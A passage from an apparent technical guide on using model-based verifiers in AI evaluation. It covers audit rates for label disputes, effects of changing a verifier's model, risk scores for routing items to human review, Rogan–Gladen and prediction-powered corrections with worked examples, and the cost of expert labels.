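Huang and colleagues replayed the rounds with only a random share of the disputes going to an adjudicator, to see whether less adjudication would have been enough. They left the other disputed labels unchanged.

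| Disputes audited in each round | Accuracy after Round 1 | After Round 2 | After Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

The labels started at 60.8%. In Round 1, the gain is roughly proportional to the share audited, as expected when items are chosen at random. The gain from auditing 75% is only about three items short of proportional, which could easily be chance.

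By Round 3, auditing 75% of disputes comes within 1.4 points (two items) of auditing them all, probably mainly because a wrong label missed in one round can be disputed again in the next. If every correctable label were disputed in all three rounds, the chance that nobody ever examined it would be 42% at the 25% rate (0.75³), 12.5% at the 50% rate and 1.6% at the 75% rate. Auditing at these rates would then achieve 58%, 88% and 98% of the full improvement. The actual figures are slightly lower, at 51%, 81% and 95%, because some wrong labels were first disputed only in a later round.

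Auditing half of the disputes is therefore reasonable for a benchmark that will go through several more rounds. A team that plans only one round would give up about half of the possible improvement by auditing only half of the disputes. The replay doesn't show that halving the audit rate halves the work, because unexamined disputes return in the next round and add to its work.

### Changing the verifier's model

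When a developer replaces the model inside a verifier, the scores of the systems it checks can change even if their outputs don't. The error rates measured with the old model no longer apply, and the new model may be no better.

Yang and colleagues had four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model choose the better of two answers on three datasets, then compared each model with the next size or release. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable improvement after correction for multiple tests, both between the smallest Qwen3 and the second smallest. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between successive MiniMax releases. On the PandaLM dataset, the largest Qwen3 scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%, although the largest has about 19 times as many parameters.

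Stronger models were less sensitive to irrelevant features, but still clearly affected by them. On the LLMBar dataset, swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The newest MiniMax model had the 14.7% rate.

Accuracy can also stay level while the type of error changes. Sun and colleagues moved three verifiers from Gemini 3 Flash to the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and tested them on 284 difficult recordings. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

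| Verifier | Accuracy, Flash | Accuracy, Pro | Balanced accuracy, Flash | Balanced accuracy, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 63.4% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| OS-Themis | 65.7% | 66.1% | 63.2% | 61.1% |
| VeriCUA | 70.4% | 73.1% | 68.3% | 69.2% |

OS-Themis became slightly more accurate, but its balanced accuracy fell because it lost more percentage points on one class than it gained on the other. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the drop on that class.

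DeepFact-Eval's accuracy also depends on the model it uses. It was 83.4% with GPT-4.1, 81.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.5% with the open-weight Qwen3-32B. By the same calculation as before, switching from GPT-4.1 to Qwen3-32B raises false acceptance from about 23% to 34% and false rejection from about 12% to 23%.

A developer should run the old and new models on the same items with expert verdicts and count the items where exactly one of them is right. McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used, checks whether those items favour one model by more than chance. Suppose that on 300 items, only the new model is right on 18 and only the old one on 8. The new model is 3.3 points more accurate, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if the models were equally good. Whether or not the new model is better, the 26 changed verdicts matter because it will raise different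 disputes. Any thresholds tuned on the old model also need retuning.

Yang and colleagues recommend reporting enough detail to trace where a change in scores came from. For a verifier, the record for each model version should include:

- the raw outputs, the number the program could read, and how it treated the rest
- the results of swapping the order of answers and of adding harmless padding
- for a panel, the correlation between its members' errors as well as its size
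- for a debate or a series of rulings, every intermediate verdict
- paired comparisons with the previous version, with their uncertainty

### Sending doubtful items to people

Average error rates don't show which verdicts a person should recheck. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) proposes a score, SCUR, for ranking a panel's decisions by risk without expert labels. It is for panels that choose between two answers.

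The method starts from the probability each judge gives to A, under normal conditions and under altered ones, such as the reverse order or stricter instructions. It fits this model to the log-odds of those probabilities:

log-odds of A = judge's responsiveness × panel's preference on the item + judge's general lean + effect of the condition + noise

The condition's effect has a part common to all judges and a part specific to each one. To predict a judge's answer, the method estimates the panel's preference from the other judges only. It then calculates three warning signals for each item:

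- *U* is high when the panel's average predicted preference is close to 50%.
- *C* is high when judges are themselves uncertain or differ from what the other judges' answers predict.
- *S* is high when altered conditions are likely to change the judges' probabilities.

The method converts each signal to a percentile among a separate set of unlabelled items, written as a number from 0 to 1, and combines them:

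SCUR = 1 − ((1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S))^(1/3)

The score gives one strong warning more weight than three moderate ones. An item with percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.66, while one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.54, although both average 0.53.

The table shows how often the panel's majority was wrong on held-out items from five datasets. The figures for the riskier half can be calculated from the first two columns.

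| Dataset | All items | Lower-risk half | Riskier half | Lower-risk half, best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 49% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 31% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 40% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 50% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 26% | 17.0% |

On MMLU, if people correctly settled the riskier half, the overall error rate would fall from 23.0% to about 3%. If they settled a random half instead, it would fall to 11.5%. On Chatbot Arena, the error rate would still be nearly 10% after people had settled half of the items. SCUR has a modest advantage over simpler measures, such as how divided or uncertain the judges are, and almost none on HaluEval. A builder could reasonably start with one of those simpler measures. SCUR also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which some hosted models don't provide.

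Disagreement between two procedures is another reason for doubt. Sun and colleagues used 1,019 recordings with human labels, of which a quick first look classified 625 as failures. That was correct for 524 of the 625 (84%). VeriCUA's fuller exploration also classified 179 of the 625 as failures, and 166 of those (93%) were real failures. Of the 446 it did not classify as failures, only 80% were real failures, so human review would be more useful there.

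Neither method can find an error that every judge makes confidently under all the conditions tested. Ba and colleagues report that SCUR is better than other methods at finding risky items on which the panel largely agrees, but such an error would still receive a low score. SCUR scores only rank items, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean a 20% chance of error.

People should therefore spend part of their checking time on a random sample of the items that the system accepts automatically. If they find 6 errors in a sample of 100, the error rate among all automatically accepted items is probably between 3% and 12%. They should draw a new sample whenever the verifier's model changes, or when the system starts checking a new producer or kind of task.

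## Reporting results that allow for the verifier's errors

Evaluators often estimate the share of a producer's outputs that are correct by reporting the share that a verifier accepts. This estimate is biased because it includes wrong outputs that the verifier accepts and leaves out correct ones that it rejects.

If a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75 checks 1,000 outputs, of which 538 are correct, it will accept about 484 of the correct outputs and 116 of the 462 wrong ones. The accepted share is 60%, about 6 points above the true share of 53.8%.

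The share of outputs this verifier accepts is higher than the share of correct outputs when fewer than 71% are correct, and lower when more are. It also understates improvement, since a 10-point rise in the share of correct outputs raises the accepted share by only 6.5 points.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the two error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Call the true share of correct outputs θ. The accepted share is then:

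accepted share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

accepted share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (accepted share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 54%. The same formula corrects the success rate in an earlier example, where a verifier of computer-use agents gave a rate of 19.4% for an agent that succeeded at 10% of its tasks. That verifier had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.88, so the corrected rate is 0.074 ÷ 0.74, or 10%.

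The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, the Youden index, is small. Suppose a weaker verifier also accepts 60% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.50. The corrected share is 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50%. If the specificity is really 0.45, the corrected share drops to 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 33%, and at 0.40 it is zero. If experts label 100 wrong outputs to measure the specificity, the estimate could easily be off by 5 points by chance. The same 5-point error with the first verifier moves the corrected share only from 54% to 50%.

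### A confidence interval that includes the calibration set

The error rates come from a calibration set, a collection of items with both a verifier verdict and an expert verdict, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that takes this into account. In its simplest form:

standard error = √(a + b + c) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

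- a = accepted share × (1 − accepted share) ÷ number of outputs the verifier judged
- b = (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of wrong items in the calibration set
- c = θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of correct items in the calibration set

Suppose the first verifier judged 1,000 outputs and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 wrong items. Then a, b and c are 0.00024, 0.00040 and 0.00026, and the standard error is 0.030 ÷ 0.65, or 4.6 points. The 95% interval is about 45% to 63%. Lee and colleagues' full version includes small adjustments for limited samples, such as adding one success and one failure to each calibration count, and gives almost the same result here.

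The usual interval around the uncorrected 60% would be 57% to 63%, which is much narrower and excludes the corrected estimate. Running the verifier on unlimited outputs would reduce only the first term, leaving a margin of about 8 points. With the same numbers of items, the interval for the weaker verifier runs from about 13% to 87%.

Lee and colleagues tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a tenth of the human votes served as the calibration set. The intervals for six models contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

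Dividing the calibration labels well between wrong and correct outputs narrows the interval somewhat. The best ratio of wrong to correct outputs is (1 − θ)√(specificity × (1 − specificity)) to θ√(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)). In the example, about 55% of the labels should go to wrong outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind and using the results to plan the rest.

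### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the verifier's average directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Experts label a random sample of the outputs, and the difference between their average and the verifier's on that sample becomes the correction:

estimate = verifier's accepted share on the unlabelled outputs + (experts' accepted share − verifier's accepted share, both on the labelled outputs)

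Suppose experts label 200 outputs and accept 112, while the verifier accepts 123 of the same 200. The verifier's acceptance rate is too high by 11 ÷ 200, or 5.5 percentage points. If it accepts 60% of another 1,000 outputs, the corrected estimate is 54.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the verifier less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = experts' accepted share + λ × (verifier's accepted share on the unlabelled outputs − verifier's accepted share on the labelled ones)

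Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the verifier. The best λ is the covariance between the expert and verifier verdicts, divided by the variance of the verifier's verdicts and multiplied by the unlabelled fraction of the outputs. Here λ is about 0.56, so the estimate is 56% − 0.56 × 1.5 points, or 55.2%.

The table shows how precise each method would be with 200 expert labels on randomly chosen outputs and 1,000 further verifier verdicts.

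| Method | Margin of error, first verifier | Margin of error, weaker verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.1 | ±37 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.4 | ±9.2 |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 | ±6.8 |

Even with the better verifier, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than one from the 200 expert labels alone. Those labels are direct evidence of how many outputs are correct, but Rogan–Gladen uses them only to estimate the verifier's error rates.

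In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this ranking of the three corrections holds in large random samples for any imperfect verifier that does better than chance. They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered method and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

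PPI++ was clearly the best of the three methods, but it may have been no better than using the human votes alone. By the standard formula, those 41 to 49 votes would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges' verdicts could add little because the judges were weak, with Youden indices between 0.14 and 0.46.

### What each method assumes

Chen and colleagues' comparison requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the outputs under study. The Rogan–Gladen estimator instead requires the verifier to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the new outputs, though the share of correct items may differ between the two.

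Lee and colleagues simulated a difference between the share of correct items in the calibration set and the share in the new outputs. The verifier had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and half of the new outputs were correct. If 75% of the calibration items are correct, the verifier's false acceptances and false rejections cancel exactly on that set, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction and gives an estimate of 60% correct. If 25% are correct, it gives 40%. Rogan–Gladen gives 50% in both cases, apart from sampling error.

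PPI++ is the better choice when experts can label a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labels come from an older set or one with extra errors planted in it. But a verifier's error rates can change with the producer. In Gupta and Joshi's example, specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 with a stronger producer. If sensitivity stayed at 0.90 and the stronger producer was right 80% of the time, the verifier would accept 88.6% of its outputs, and a correction using the old specificity would estimate the producer's accuracy at 98%.

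### Comparing two producers

Comparisons between producers are particularly vulnerable to verifier errors, because the verifier may make different errors on each producer. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which evaluators use one model's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions as the key for scoring better models. If each better model is right wherever the first model is right, every further question it gets right lowers its score, because the key is wrong on that question. The resulting ranking is exactly reversed.

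Using one calibration set for both producers does not solve this. With a shared sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the difference is the difference in accepted shares divided by the Youden index. If the verifier accepts a larger share of the worse producer's outputs, the corrected difference still has the wrong sign and is larger than the uncorrected one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

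| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Accepted shares, uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's Youden index was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ identified the right leader but overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. In mathematics, the difference between the two indices could have been chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were almost equal. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the index for each producer and the difference between them with an interval, but considers an interval that includes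 zero necessary, not sufficient, for sharing calibration. A separate calibration set for each producer is safer but doubles the number of labels.

The same problem affects comparisons of one producer under different conditions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an interactive evaluation in which six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists. Follow-up messages either neutrally asked the model to reconsider or pressured it, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims.

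On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's overall F1 was 0.916. But it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable responses (33.3%) in one condition and 1 of 38 (2.6%) in another. The study could not rule out chance as the reason for the differences between conditions.

Crayton got a clearer answer by having another model label the same 300 cases under each message. According to the scorer, telling a model that the user was confident in its knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral message. According to the labels, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

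The Rogan–Gladen correction helped little in this study. For a message that also insisted that the invented thing was real, the rise was 11.3 points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to the labels. The corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with a wide interval (−14.6 to +19.7) because the calibration set had only 48 responses per condition. The labels came from Mistral Large 3, not from people, so the study shows that the scorer's comparisons can differ from another model's, but not which model's comparisons are right.

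### Corrected values below zero

Calibration sets also fail when the event being counted is rare. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four models recommended films, toys or businesses that were not in the catalogue. A judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each title matched a catalogue entry, and one person labelled 201 of the titles to measure the judge's errors.

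For films, the judge estimated that 0.6% to 2.7% of titles were outside the catalogue, depending on the model. The Rogan–Gladen correction pushed three of the four estimates below zero. Ravikumar attributes this to the calibration set, which had only three films from outside the catalogue. Three is too few, since a judge that caught all three could still have a specificity as low as 37%.

However, the published error figures suggest a more direct cause. They imply that the judge rejected one of the 40 films in the catalogue, a false rejection rate of 2.5%. At that rate, it should report at least about 2.5% of titles as invented even for a model that invents nothing, but it reported less than that for three of the four models. One error in 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 13%, so the set was too small in both classes.

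Resetting a negative estimate to zero would hide this problem. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result, which is reasonable if readers also see the interval based on human labels. For films, that interval ran from 0.6% to 7.2%. The correction had a much less drastic effect for toys, where about half the recommendations were not in the catalogue. The range across the four models widened from 49.3–61.0% to 44.4–65.4%.

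### What to publish

A reader can judge a corrected figure, or recalculate it with better error rates, if the report gives:

- the uncorrected accepted share and the number of outputs behind it
- the correction used, and an interval that covers both the verdicts and the calibration set
- the number of correct and wrong items in the calibration set, how the evaluators chose them, and which producer they came from
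- sensitivity, specificity and the Youden index, with intervals, for each producer or condition compared
- for any comparison, whether the calibration was shared, and an interval for the difference itself

When the Youden index is low or differs between producers, the better response is to collect more labels or make a weaker claim. Trying different formulas until one gives a clear answer is a mistake.

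### How many expert labels a verifier saves

Since the corrections all need expert labels, a verifier is useful for estimating accuracy only if it reduces how many. With unlimited verdicts and the best weighting, each expert label is worth this many labels used alone:

label multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × Youden index² ÷ (accepted share × (1 − accepted share))

Here ρ is the correlation between the expert and verifier verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than the limit set by ρ, and that the multiplier on the expert-labeled data cannot exceed 2 if the verifier is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

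For example, suppose the producer is right on 90 of 100 questions and the verifier also gives the right verdict on 90. The verifier's verdicts are most informative if it catches all ten wrong answers and its ten errors are all rejections of correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and the multiplier is 1.8.

The theorem applies when scores are yes-or-no and experts label a random sample. A slightly weaker version covers graded scores. The theorem doesn't apply when the verifier is more accurate than the producer, which is possible if the verifier can run tests or inspect files the producer didn't use. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

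The next table applies the formula to the two example verifiers and to two systems described earlier, using their published or derived error rates.

| Verifier | Correct outputs | What 200 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker example | 50% | 210 |
| First example | 54% | 360 |
| DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 | 61% | 350 |
| DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 | 61% | 430 |
| Universal Verifier on GPT-5.2 | 50% | 400 |

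DeepFact-Eval is right about research claims far more often than the reports it checks, so the theorem does not limit it. But even its stronger version only about doubles the value of a label.

The savings can be even smaller. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model judges with workers' ratings of AI responses and found that adding the judges' predictions did not consistently improve precision over the human ratings alone. The best judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By the formula above, that could make 100 labels as informative as about 109 at most.

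### Break-even costs

High accuracy does not guarantee a saving, since it can hide a high false acceptance rate. Choi and colleagues calculated how many labels direct auditing would need for each label needed to calibrate a verifier for the Rogan–Gladen method. With the best division of labels and unlimited verdicts, the ratio is:

label efficiency = θ(1 − θ) × Youden index² ÷ (θ√(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)) + (1 − θ)√(specificity × (1 − specificity)))²

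A value above 1 favours the verifier. The first example verifier scores 0.80 and the weaker one 0.04.

Choi and colleagues had eight models verify one another's answers, which made 56 pairs. Only 6 pairs had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but its ratio was only 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many labels as auditing the answers directly. GPT-5.5 judged the answers of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B with 89% accuracy, and its ratio was 1.45, the highest of all.

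Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen method. If half of the outputs are correct, the most favourable case, a verifier with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both to beat human labels alone. If 90% are correct, it needs about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

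Whether a verifier saves money also depends on what it costs to run. For the six favourable pairs, Choi and colleagues calculated the price of a human label above which the verifier becomes cheaper. The prices were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. The pair at $21.55 was only slightly more efficient than direct auditing, so labels would have to be expensive for the saving to cover the cost of the verdicts.

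These results are too optimistic in assuming that evaluators can pick the right number of correct and wrong outputs to label. Nobody knows which outputs are wrong until an expert checks them, so finding enough wrong ones can take many more labels. The results are too pessimistic in another way, because they rely on the Rogan–Gladen method. In large samples, a well-tuned PPI++ is at least as precise as expert labels alone, though with few labels, estimating its tuning parameter λ adds error.

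In the DeepFact study, an expert verdict cost about $12 and one from DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 cost $1.16. Suppose a team wants to use PPI++ to estimate what share of a research system's claims are supported, as precisely as it could with 1,000 expert labels. At those prices, the cheapest combination would be about 726 expert labels and 2,019 verifier verdicts, which would cost about $11,050 instead of $12,000, a saving of 8%. If expert labels cost less than about $8 each, the verifier would save no money. It could still be worth running to find individual claims that are wrong, since a random audit can't find errors in claims it doesn't sample.

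A cheaper way to save labels is to use the producer's stated confidence. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers into groups by confidence, had auditors check a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and weighted the results by group size. This method works even if the confidence figures are inaccurate, as long as they separate better answers from worse ones. In simulations with 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample, which would need roughly a quarter more labels to match it. Checking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence groups and too few of those were checked.
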